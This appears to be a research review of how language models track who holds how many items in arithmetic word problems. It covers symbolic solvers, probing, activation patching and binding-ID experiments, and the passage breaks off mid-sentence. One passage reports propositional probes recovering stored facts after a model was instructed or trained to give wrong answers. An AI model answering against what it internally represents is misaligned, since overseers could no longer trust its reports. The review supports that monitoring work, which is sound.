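# How language models track who has how many in arithmetic word problems

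## What a solver must track in a story about gifts and purchases

An arithmetic word problem is a short story that ends in a question requiring a calculation. In one common kind, people or places hold countable things, the things change hands or run out, and the question asks how many somebody has. Psychologists have used such problems to study how children understand text, and computer scientists have built programs to solve them. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They answer many of these problems correctly, but they could reach the right number either by following the story or by using a shortcut.

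*World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) uses a very simple example: Alice has 7 apples and Bob has 4. Alice gives Bob 3. How many does Bob have?

Alice and Bob are the entities in this story. An entity is any person, place or container that can hold an amount. An event is a sentence that changes one or more amounts. The gift is a transfer, which is an event that lowers one entity's amount and raises another's by the same number. The state is the full list of who holds how many at a given point, and here it fits in a small table.

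| | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Change | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| After the gift | 4 | 7 | 11 |

### The signed sum and its exceptions

For stories made of gains, losses and gifts, one formula gives every entry in the table:

final amount = starting amount + s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ

Here q is the number of things in an event, and s is +1 if the entity gains them, −1 if it loses them and 0 if the event does not affect it. This gives 4 + 3 = 7 for Bob and 7 − 3 = 4 for Alice.

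Whether a solver should add or subtract a number depends on the entity's role. When Alice gives Bob 3 items, the 3 counts as +3 for Bob and −3 for Alice. If Bob gives Alice 3 instead, both signs flip, although the words are the same. The solver therefore can't determine the sign from the word "gives" alone and has to track who gives, who receives, and which of them the question is about.

If Alice buys 2 apples for 3 dollars, she gains apples and loses dollars, so the table needs a column for each kind of thing she holds. Most stories mention only the side of the purchase that matters. In a problem from Opedal and colleagues, Will starts with 83 dollars and spends 47 on a game, and the game is not part of the calculation.

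The order of plain gains and losses does not affect the final amount, because a sum is the same in any order. Opedal and colleagues describe a school cafeteria that has 14 apples, uses 13 for lunch and buys 49 more. It ends with 14 − 13 + 49 = 50, and it would also end with 50 if it bought the apples first. Only the intermediate amount would change, from 1 apple to 63. Order can, however, affect whether the events are possible. Kumar and Kumar (2022), in *OLGA*, a system that generates problems about gifts, count a problem as consistent only if the giver owns enough to give. By that standard, a cafeteria with 14 apples could not use 20 before buying more, even though the arithmetic would still work.

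The formula fails for other sentences, such as "Bob gives away half of his apples." Bob ends with 4/2 + 3 = 5 apples if he does this before Alice's gift, but (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 if he does it afterwards. The number he gives away isn't in the text, so the solver has to know how many apples he has at that moment. If he gives the half to Alice, her amount also depends on his.

"Bob now has ten apples" causes a different difficulty because it sets the amount directly. The solver must ignore Bob's earlier gains and losses and count from 10. The answer is 10 if this sentence comes after Alice's gift and 13 if it comes before.

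Each of these events turns an amount x into mx + b. A gain or a loss has m = 1, with b equal to plus or minus the number in the text. Giving away half has m = 1/2 and b = 0, and "now has ten" has m = 0 and b = 10. Events with m = 1 can happen in any order without changing the result. If any event has a different m, the order generally matters, and a solver that only collects signed numbers from the text will go wrong.

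### Four jobs, and what a correct answer leaves open

Solving the problem as intended involves four jobs. The solver must bind each number to its owner, 7 to Alice and 4 to Bob. (In language models, an owner and its number may share an abstract marker called a binding ID.) It must update the amounts to account for the gift, either as soon as it reads that sentence (incremental tracking) or by waiting for the question and then combining the relevant events (deferred aggregation). It must select the amount the question is about, which is Bob's current amount rather than Alice's or the one he started with. Finally, it must compute 4 + 3.

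A correct answer doesn't show that all four took place. In the running example, Bob's final amount, 7, is also the amount Alice started with, so a solver that ignored the gift and reported the wrong person's apples would still be marked correct. A problem from Kumar and Kumar is a better test. Stephen grew 72 carrots and Daniel grew 25, Stephen gave Daniel 13, and the question asks how many Daniel has now. The table shows the answers that various mistakes would produce in each story.

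| What the solver does | Bob's apples | Daniel's carrots |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 7 | 38 |
| Binds the giver's starting amount to the receiver | 10 | 85 |
| Leaves out the gift | 4 | 25 |
| Applies the gift with the wrong sign | 1 | 12 |
| Selects the giver's final amount | 4 | 59 |
| Selects the giver's starting amount | 7 | 72 |

Each mistake in the carrot story produces a different wrong answer, unlike in the apple story, where 4 could come from either of two mistakes and the correct answer, 7, could also come from a mistake. But a solver that always adds the last two numbers it has seen will still get the carrot story's correct answer, 38, without keeping track of Daniel.

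Shortcuts like this can solve many of the problems in real problem sets. For *Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization*, Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2014) collected 395 addition and subtraction problems for children in the third to fifth grade. Their baseline was a version of their solver that treated every event as an increase, so it never had to decide who gained and who lost. It still solved 48.9% of the problems overall and 71.4% in one of the three collections that made up the set.

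Opedal and colleagues ran a more direct test on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They asked it the original question of each problem and, in a separate prompt, a question about an intermediate part of the same story. GPT-3 answered both correctly in 46.0% of cases. In another 25.7% it got the original question right and the intermediate one wrong, so more than a third of its correct final answers came with a wrong intermediate answer. Opedal and colleagues read this as a sign of heuristics, but concede that the wording of the intermediate questions, which came from templates, may explain some of the failures. A model might also represent an amount internally in one prompt and fail to report it in another. GPT-3 is also an old model, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Even for a more accurate model, though, a correct final answer would not prove that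 the model had tracked the amounts through the story.

A solver can also calculate correctly and still get the wrong answer, by misreading the story. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988) asked children to recall problems as well as solve them. Children who solved a problem correctly tended to recall its structure accurately, and the wrong answers were correct solutions to the story as the children had misread it.

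### Programs that write the state down

Older solvers keep their state where a person can inspect it. They differ in what they store and when they do the arithmetic.

Walter Kintsch and James Greeno published an influential theory of how people solve arithmetic word problems in 1985. *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems* (Fletcher, 1985) turned it into a program, WORDPRO, that simulates a third-grader. The program's basic unit is a set schema, a form with slots for the kind of object, the quantity, the owner and the time. A second form, the transfer schema, has slots for a start set, a transfer set and a result set.

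In Fletcher's example, Joe had three marbles, Tom gave him five more, and the problem is to find how many Joe has now. The first sentence produces a set of 3 marbles with Joe as owner. The second produces a set of 5 marbles, also with Joe as owner, and a note that they were given. Because the two sets have the same owner, a rule opens a transfer schema, assigns the 3 as the start and the 5 as the transfer, and requests a result set that belongs to Joe. The question supplies that set, with its quantity as the goal. Counting begins only once the schema is complete, when another rule puts three mental blocks and then five more into short-term memory and counts them.

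On the Alice and Bob story, the same rules would make Bob's 4 the start set and the 3 the transfer set. Alice's 7 would get its own set schema but no place in Bob's transfer schema, so the program would answer correctly without working out that Alice has 4 left. It calculates a new total only for the owner named in the question, and only after reading the question. Kintsch (1983) states explicitly in *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems* that the arithmetic operations come after the problem representation is complete.

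WORDPRO solved all 14 problem types that Fletcher designed it for, including those that ask what somebody had at the beginning. But each problem needed only one addition or subtraction, and the program's input was a list of propositions instead of English text. The propositions already specified who "him" was, so a good part of the binding was done before the program ran.

Hosseini and colleagues started from the English text. Their program, ARIS, splits a problem into fragments and updates the state after each one. Everything hangs on the verb, which ARIS assigns to one of seven categories. An observation ("there were 28 bales of hay in the barn") sets an amount. Positive and negative verbs raise or lower the amount of a single holder. The remaining four categories concern two holders, and they amount to the four possible pairs of signs:

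| Category | First holder | Second holder | Example verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive transfer | + | − | borrowed |
| Negative transfer | − | + | placed (in a drawer) |
| Construct | + | + | added (to a mix) |
| Destroy | − | − | ate (someone's potatoes) |

In the Alice and Bob story, the two observations set Alice's amount to 7 and Bob's to 4. "Gives" is a negative transfer with Alice as the first holder and Bob as the second, so Alice's amount becomes 4 and Bob's becomes 7, which is the answer to the question. Unlike WORDPRO, ARIS also computes Alice's new amount, and it has both amounts before it processes the question.

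Observations also let ARIS work backwards. In one problem, Liz has 9 kittens, gives some to Joan and then has 5 left. ARIS records Liz's amount after the gift as 9 − x. It then matches this to the observed 5 and solves 9 − x = 5 to find that Joan got 4. This is another "now has" sentence, but here ARIS uses it to find a number the story left out rather than to replace a known one.

When Hosseini and colleagues trained ARIS on two of their collections and tested it on the third, it solved 77.7% of the problems. A rival program by Nate Kushman and colleagues, which matched texts to equation templates and kept no state, solved 64.0% in the same test. When Hosseini and colleagues mixed all the problems together, making the training and test problems more alike, the rival did slightly better than ARIS, 81.8% to 79.5%. An explicit state therefore helped most when the test stories differed from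 the training stories. But even with hand-checked verb categories, ARIS failed on 16% of the problems, including a simple gift story in which Sally has 27 Pokémon cards and Dan gives her 41 more. Hosseini and colleagues attributed that failure to faulty parsing of the sentence.

Opedal and colleagues' MathWorld formalism represents the state as a graph. Each node is a container that records who holds what and how many. (Opedal and Hosseini both use "entity" for the thing held, such as apples, while this report uses it for the holder.) The edges represent relations between quantities, including transfers, rates, comparisons and parts of a whole, which together cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

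A transfer edge always runs from a container before an event to the same holder's container after it. Alice's gift therefore needs two edges, both labelled with the quantity 3, the sender Alice and the recipient Bob:

- Alice, 7 apples → Alice, x₁ apples, which gives x₁ = 7 − 3
- Bob, 4 apples → Bob, x₂ apples, which gives x₂ = 4 + 3

The holder's role determines which line subtracts and which adds, as in the signed sum. The question refers to x₂. Old amounts stay in the graph, so a solver could also answer how many apples Bob had before. Annotators drew graphs like this for 1,019 problems. They saw each problem's question only after drawing everything that came before it, so that the graph would describe the whole story and not just the part the question was about.

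Opedal and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to draw these graphs. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, 50 worked examples in its prompt, but even on the easiest collection of problems, its graphs led to the right answer only about a third of the time. Codex may still have had some idea of the state, since one misplaced property can make a graph wrong.

 A model can also keep track of amounts in a form that has nothing to do with containers and edges.

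### Tools for looking inside a transformer

Nobody designed a place in a language model for the table of amounts, so researchers have to look for it among the model's internal numbers. These models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or numbers). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the token's residual stream.

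Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings over a weighted mixture of the information they carry. Each layer has several heads, plus a component that processes each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector, and in a word problem that next token may be the answer.

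In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the apple story, the vectors at "Bob has 4" therefore cannot include the later gift, and the model never revises them. If the model computes Bob's new amount before the question, it has to store the 7 at a later token, and an attention head can still retrieve the old 4 by mistake. The vectors at the gift also cannot reflect that the question will be about Bob. A model that writes out its steps can put the new amount in its own text and look it up there. A model that answers directly, without written steps or hidden reasoning text, has to do all the tracking in its vectors.

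A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from such vectors. They might run a model on thousands of stories, save the vector at one token and layer each time, and train the probe to predict Bob's current amount. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the vector contains information about that amount. The probe has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could do the tracking itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes more generally that restricting probes to simple functions avoids trivial results.

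A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed the model did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, likewise urge care about what follows from the presence of information. The problem is worse than usual for amounts. If a vector holds Bob's 4 and the gift of 3 separately, each in a simple linear form, a linear probe can add them and output 7 even if the model never added them.

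Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from the other, and check how this affects the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this an interchange intervention and explains it with a network that adds three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a certain location. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copy what it holds at that location into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location merely correlates with the sum and the network ignores it, the output will stay at 6. Geiger and colleagues also construct a network in which a probe finds information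 that plays no causal role.

Suppose that in the second story Bob starts with 12 apples and Alice gives him 5, so he ends with 17. Researchers patch one vector from this story into the original, where Bob starts with 4 and receives 3. If the vector supplies Bob's starting amount, the answer should change from 7 to 12 + 3 = 15. If it supplies the size of the gift, the answer should be 4 + 5 = 9, and if it supplies the total, 17. If the answer stays at 7, the swap gives no evidence that the model uses anything in that vector, though another copy of the information elsewhere could have compensated for the change.

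Interventions also have weaknesses. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews methods that use probes to remove or alter a property inside a model. It reports concerns from earlier work that the model may still be able to recover what the intervention should have removed, and that the effect may come from damage to other, related properties. Patching a whole vector raises the second concern, since the vector at "4" may carry Bob's name and the number's position in the story along with the amount. It helps to choose the second story so that each explanation predicts a different number, and to repeat the swap with a story in which only the names differ.

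## How a model marks which value belongs to whom

Once a model has read that Alice has 7 apples and Bob has 4, its vectors have to represent the two names, the two numbers, and which number belongs to whom. The model has to get these pairings from the story, because it can't have learned them in training the way it can learn that Paris is the capital of France. Psychologists use the term "binding problem" for the similar question of how a person recognizes that a feature belongs to one object and not to another.

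Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models usually give an owner and its value the same abstract marker, called a binding ID, and later use it to get from one to the other. This is less direct than copying the name "Alice" into the vector at "7", which would be the simplest solution. The marker works much like a cloakroom number, which is on both the coat's ticket and the owner's ticket but doesn't describe the coat or the owner.

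### Content plus marker

The account has four steps:

1. The model creates a marker for each pair in the text: 0 for the first pair, 1 for the second, and so on. The marker doesn't depend on who the owner is or what the value is.
2. At the owner's name, the model stores the name and the marker.
3. At the value, it stores the value and the same marker.
4. When a question names an owner, the model retrieves the value whose marker matches.

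Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model combines content and marker by simply adding two vectors. For an owner e, a value a and a pair number k:

vector at the owner = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at the value = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms are the content and the b terms are the marker. Owners and values have their own versions of the marker, so b_E(0) and b_A(0) may be different vectors. They match in the sense that both stand for pair 0. Applied to the apple story, the formula gives:

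| Token | Content | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f_E(Alice) | b_E(0) |
| 7 | f_A(7) | b_A(0) |
| Bob | f_E(Bob) | b_E(1) |
| 4 | f_A(4) | b_A(1) |

Suppose researchers swap the markers on the two numbers and change nothing else, so the 7 has marker 1 and the 4 has marker 0. The model should then answer that Alice starts with 4 apples and Bob with 7. If it also uses these amounts to calculate the result of the gift of 3, it should end with 4 − 3 = 1 for Alice and 7 + 3 = 10 for Bob. Bob's 10 is the wrong answer that comes from binding the giver's starting amount to the receiver.

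These predictions for amounts are inferred from the formula. In their experiments, Feng and Steinhardt used countries, foods, shapes and other words as values.

### Replacing one half of a pair

The main task describes two people, for example Alice, who lives in the capital city of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital city of Thailand. The question is which city one of them lives in, so the model has to retrieve the right country and then name its capital. Unless otherwise noted, the model was LLaMA-30b, which Meta released in 2023.

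If the vectors at a value contain only that value and a marker, researchers should be able to replace the value without changing whom it belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. To test it, they ran the model on a second text with different people and countries, and copied the vectors at its first country into the run on the original text. If that country was Japan, it would have marker 0, as France does in the original, so the model should now place Alice in Tokyo. The model did give a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob stayed the same.

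They then replaced the first name as well. The model now answered a question about the new person with the new country, but when asked about Alice, whose name was no longer in the vectors, it gave all the options roughly equal probabilities. In each test they replaced the vectors at every layer and held the vectors for the rest of the story fixed, so that the change could not spread to later tokens. They also had to replace the vectors at the token right after each name, because the model stores part of the owner's marker there.

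A model could also pass this test by pairing things by their position in the text. Researchers can check this in LLaMA and Pythia, the two model families in the study, because these models apply a token's position separately at each layer instead of storing it in the residual stream. This lets researchers change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names' vectors until they had swapped, then did the same with the two countries. Moving the names hardly changed the answers, which should have reversed if position determined the pairs.

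A country gradually became a more likely answer as it moved to a later position, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a bias in how the model answers, separate from binding. To correct for it when they calculate accuracy, they subtract each candidate's median log probability across all questions before checking which candidate scores highest. The corrected accuracy is a good measure of which pairs the vectors contain, but it can be higher than the accuracy of the answers a user would see.

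### Exchanging the markers

Researchers can't read a marker directly off a vector, because the content is mixed in with it. For an exchange, however, they only need the difference between two markers. Feng and Steinhardt collected the vectors at the first and second country in many texts, 500 samples in all, and averaged the difference between them. The countries varied at random, so their contents cancelled out and left

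Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

Adding this difference to the first value's vector changes its marker from 0 to 1. For Alice's 7, the sum would be

f_A(7) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(7) + b_A(1).

Subtracting it from the vector at the 4 does the reverse. The same procedure works for the owners' markers. Feng and Steinhardt call these changes mean interventions, and measured how often the model still answered according to the original text:

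| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Values' markers exchanged | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Owners' markers exchanged | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both exchanged | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model named the other person's city almost every time. If it had lost track of the pairs, it would have been right about half the time, since there were two candidates. The last row shows that the changes did little damage, because a second exchange undid the effect of the first. Feng and Steinhardt also repeated the experiment with vectors of the same length in random directions, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

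Exchanging the markers also works when the model has to reason further with what it retrieves. In one task, the text places Elizabeth in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. The model must name the colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b, a larger version of the model, reached accuracies of 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. These fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the markers on one side, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they exchanged them on both sides. A word problem also requires a further step after retrieval, but that step is a calculation rather than a second lookup.

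### Markers from other tasks

If the markers were peculiar to sentences about capital cities, there would be little reason to expect them in stories about apples. Feng and Steinhardt therefore took markers from one task and used them in another. They started with texts about three people and three countries and removed the differences between the markers, which brought accuracy close to chance. Then they added the differences they had measured in another task:

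| Source of the markers | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| The same facts, with all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No markers added | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |
| Chance | 0.33 |

The second row rules out a grammatical explanation. Its texts have the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so each sentence contains two name-country pairs instead of one, yet the markers still transfer almost perfectly. The colours and shapes come from sentences such as "The square is green", which mention no people.

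The biography task, which Feng and Steinhardt call BIOS, transferred poorly. Each value is a description about a sentence long, from which the model has to infer the person's occupation. The information is spread over many tokens, and they did not expect an intervention on values to work there. Numbers may pose the same difficulty. LLaMA's tokenizer splits them into single digits, so 72, the number of Stephen's carrots, takes up two tokens, while 7, the number of Alice's apples, takes up one. An intervention on only the first digit could fail even if the model marks the whole number.

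In texts with three pairs, swapping the markers had the expected effect on most tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families.

They also tried statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." This is closer to a word problem, where a number belongs to both a person and a kind of thing. Exchanges reduced accuracy to 0.03 or less whichever part the question asked for, and a double exchange restored it to at least 0.99. But one part was always the same in both statements (Italy in this example), so the model could tell the statements apart by the name alone. If Alice and Bob both have apples and dollars, neither the name nor the thing alone identifies a number.

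### Markers that lie close together

The markers behave more like positions in a continuous space than like separate labels. Feng and Steinhardt first erased the difference between two pairs in LLaMA-13b, so that the model could only guess. They then added artificial markers, made by combining the differences between real ones in various proportions. Two of these markers restored the model's accuracy if they were far enough apart, but accuracy stayed near 50% when they were close together. Even combinations well outside the region between the original markers worked, including some with negative proportions.

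Valid markers therefore form a continuous subspace, a small set of directions within a much larger vector space, and distance in this subspace determines how well the model can tell two pairs apart. Random vectors don't work as markers because most directions lie outside the subspace. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare markers, since the calculation that sets a head's attention weights could measure this kind of distance.

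In a story with many owners, binding could fail if two markers lie close together. For example, the model may give the fifth child the sixth child's amount. The formula does not make the markers of a 7 and an 8 closer than those of a 7 and a 70, so confusion between similar amounts would need another explanation.

### First owner, second owner, third owner

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of what the markers encode is the order in which things appear in the text. They used texts about seven objects in seven boxes and collected the vectors at the box's name in the question. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and identified a direction in the middle layers that sorts the boxes by this order. In Llama2-7B, the direction is clearly visible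 at layer 8.

Moving along this direction changes the answer. One text puts coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat in six other boxes. Dai and colleagues asked what Box Z contains and shifted the vector at "Z" by one to six steps. The model answered:

| Steps | Object that many places after the coffee | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
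| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The third step gave the map again because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, and a shift can fall short of the next range or skip it. Across Dai and colleagues' datasets, three steps still made the fourth value the most common answer. They saw similar results in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

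This is consistent with the finding that position hardly matters, because position is where a token stands in the text, while order is whether its owner comes first, second or third. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler of various lengths at the start, such as "I will find out that", which moves every box to a later position without changing their order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. When Feng and Steinhardt moved a name to a new position, the vector they moved presumably still encoded that the name had come first.

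Dai and colleagues concluded, however, that this direction mainly encodes order, which the model then uses for binding. When they rewrote some texts so that the objects and boxes were no longer related, as in "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around", the order of the objects still matched that of the boxes along this direction almost as well as before. They also point out that they studied only the vectors in the question and inferred changes in the binding ID from the model's answers, so their experiments don't explain how the model assigns order while it processes the text.

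A simple count of owners works well when each owner has one value. But in a word problem, Alice may start with 7 apples, buy 2 and lose 1, so three numbers belong to her. In a 2025 conference version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui examined a comparable case in which one box holds three of the seven objects. They tried to recover all three objects' positions in the order from the vector at the box's name. This took more than 20 dimensions, far more than with one object per box, and worked better for some objects than for others. The values were again words, and the text listed the objects without describing any changes to a box's contents.

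### A grid of owners and relations

A person can also have several values of different kinds, such as a number of apples and a number of dollars. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies such cases in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In one of its texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The paper numbers the people and the relations in the order the text introduces them. Jose is person 2 and living somewhere is relation 2, so Berlin has the coordinates (2, 2).

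A linear method could read both coordinates from the vectors at the city names in a middle layer, using only two to five dimensions. The cities formed a grid when their vectors were plotted along the two main dimensions, with people along one axis and relations along the other. The grid appeared in 13 patterns of text, including some in which not every person had every relation. A linear fit still explained about 95% of the variation in the coordinates.

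Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses the grid by shifting the vector at a city name to other points on the grid and asking the model a question whose answer was that city. The city's score was highest when the vector lay in the city's own cell and fell as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors within this subspace made the answers much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

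If numbers behave like cities, Alice's apples, Alice's dollars, Bob's apples and Bob's dollars would each have their own cell in the grid, and the model could find the right one from the owner and the kind of thing in the question. Red marbles and blue marbles might be harder to keep apart than apples and dollars, because relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar representations in the grid. Dai and colleagues did not test this.

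The grid also doesn't transfer perfectly between subjects. A projection that Dai and colleagues fitted to texts on one subject worked unevenly on others until they corrected for a shift between the two sets of vectors. Their formula has a separate shift for each cell, and if they applied it that way, some of the improvement was automatic. Their result may still be compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's transfer of markers between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt transferred only the differences between markers, and a shift that affects all the vectors equally would cancel out.

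### Reading out who has what

If an owner and its value have matching markers, researchers should be able to list the facts a model has stored without asking it questions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool to do this and tested it on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The words come from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.

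The tool first runs a separate linear probe for each category over the tokens to detect which word from that category's list, if any, is present at each one. In the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the name probe should find Greg and Laura, and the occupation probe should find the two jobs. The tool then compares the marker at each job with the markers at the names and assigns the job to the name whose marker is closest. The output is a list of statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which Feng and colleagues call propositions.

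For the comparison, they needed to find the directions that hold the markers. They took texts with two people and moved the markers of both name-value pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could no longer distinguish the pairs and gave the right answer a probability of about one half. They then calculated how much this probability would rise if they pushed the vector at a name in one direction and the vector at a value in another. It rises only if the model treats the two pushes as a match. Doing this for all pairs of directions produces a matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, and they used its 50 strongest dimensions as the binding subspace.

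Swapping two names' components in this subspace made the model swap their countries. This also worked in texts with three people, although Feng and colleagues had found the subspace using texts with only two. Swapping components in random subspaces failed whatever their size, either because it didn't move the markers or because it moved the names along with them.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on texts from a simple template, then tested them on stories that GPT-3.5-turbo had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probes' output with the probed model's answers to direct questions about each fact. The probes did about as well as direct questioning on all three kinds of text, measured by the overlap between the extracted facts and the true ones. Getting all six facts of a text right was harder, and on the Spanish stories the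 probes did this much less often than direct questioning, possibly because the food probe worked poorly in Spanish. The stories also used the same lists of words as the template, so the results show that the method can handle new phrasing, but not that it works on text about any subject.

In some cases the probes were more reliable than the model's answers. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before a text, the answers got worse, but the probes still recovered the facts. The same happened after they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model linked the values to the wrong owners. In a word problem, too, a model might link both starting amounts to the right owners and make a mistake later.

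The probes are less dependable with three people. The similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though exchanging their markers worked. Feng and colleagues think their 50 dimensions may include directions unrelated to binding, or miss part of the real subspace. Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the grid on a set-up from Feng and colleagues in which occupational stereotypes can mislead a model about people's genders. With the grid, they identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.95 when the text agreed with the stereotype and 0.94 when it did not. They report that this is better than the average accuracy of the propositional probes.

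Using propositional probes on the apple story would first require training a probe for numbers. Even then, the probes would probably recover only the stated facts, that Alice has 7 and Bob has 4. Bob's amount after the gift doesn't appear in the text, so there is no token where a probe for stated values would naturally find it. Feng and colleagues list state changes among the things researchers would need to understand better before extending the method to richer texts.

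### Where the account does not hold or lacks tests

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which a model does write the owner straight into the value, or in this case the label into the option. They call this direct binding. The task is a multiple-choice question in which the options come first:

- C: Negative
- A: Positive

In another task, the model reads a list of lettered options, including "Negative" and "Positive", then a film review, and has to answer with the letter of the right option. LLaMA-30b could not do this, but Tulu-13b, which has had extra training on instructions, could. Feng and Steinhardt prepared a second list with the letters swapped, so that A stood for "Negative" and C for "Positive". Then they copied the vectors at the end of each line from the second list into the first. For "Negative", copying the vectors at "ative" and the space after it was enough to change the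 model's choice of letter almost completely.

Binding IDs can't explain this result. "Negative" is the first option in both lists, so its content and marker should be the same in both, and copying its vectors should make no difference. The vectors must have contained the letter itself.

A similar experiment could show which method a model uses for amounts. One story would begin "Alice has 7 apples and Bob has 4", and the other "Bob has 7 apples and Alice has 4". Researchers would copy the vectors at the 7 from the second story into the first. If the model uses binding IDs, nothing should change, because the 7 belongs to the first pair in both stories, but if it uses direct binding, the copied vectors would link the 7 to Bob.

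A gift adds a complication because its number concerns two people at once. *Slot Machines* (2026) looks at a comparable case, in which one word takes part in two relations, such as a food that Alice prepares and Bob consumes. It reports that open-source models struggle to store both links at a single token, while the most advanced models manage it. It is not yet known how they do this. They might combine each name and verb into one vector, keep the two links in separate slots, or place one of them on a neighbouring token. The 3 in "Alice gives Bob 3" seems to require a similar mechanism.

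The original evidence comes from two older models, LLaMA and Pythia, but later work has found related mechanisms in newer ones. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied two Gemma and two Llama models from 2024 and 2025 on texts about objects in boxes. When they changed the marker inside the relevant attention heads, the model attended to the corresponding object and its answer shifted accordingly. The two families differed in where the marker was. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. The marker was clearly present in both queries and keys in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models.

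Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, even found signs of binding IDs in small networks they trained from scratch on varied data. Matching markers may not fully explain how a model finds a value, however. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes retrieval as a mixture of three mechanisms and some of the earlier tests of order-based retrieval as too narrow. No published experiment seems to have swapped binding IDs inside a model released in 2026 or a large commercial model.

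The biggest gap for word problems is that no published test of binding IDs seems to use numbers as the values. The markers work with countries, foods and shapes, so they plausibly work with numbers too. But numbers are different tokens from these words, and the same number can appear more than once in a problem. In the texts of Feng and colleagues, the two people never share a country, an occupation or a food, whereas in a word problem Alice and Bob may both have 4 apples, and one of them may later receive 4 more. Binding IDs could still work here, because each 4 has its own vector and could have its own marker. However, an experiment would have to track which 4 the model retrieved, because the answer alone would not reveal it.

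## How a model finds an entity's value when asked

Markers record which value belongs to whom, but the model must still find the right value to answer a question such as "How many apples does Bob have?" Attention heads must move Bob's number, 4, to the last token of the prompt, and some mechanism must direct them to it instead of to Alice's number.

### A pointer and a matching address

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of search a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second person", to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, alongside information the model may need later (the payload). The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where an attention head compares it with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the payload from the token whose address matches.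 The pointer produces the head's query vector and the address produces the key vector, as described in the previous section.

This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before the question. The model can store addresses alongside facts that might matter and build the pointer only when it reaches the question.

In the experiments, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Bob might use beer and Carla coffee, and the question asks what Carla believes her container holds. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers with two lookbacks:

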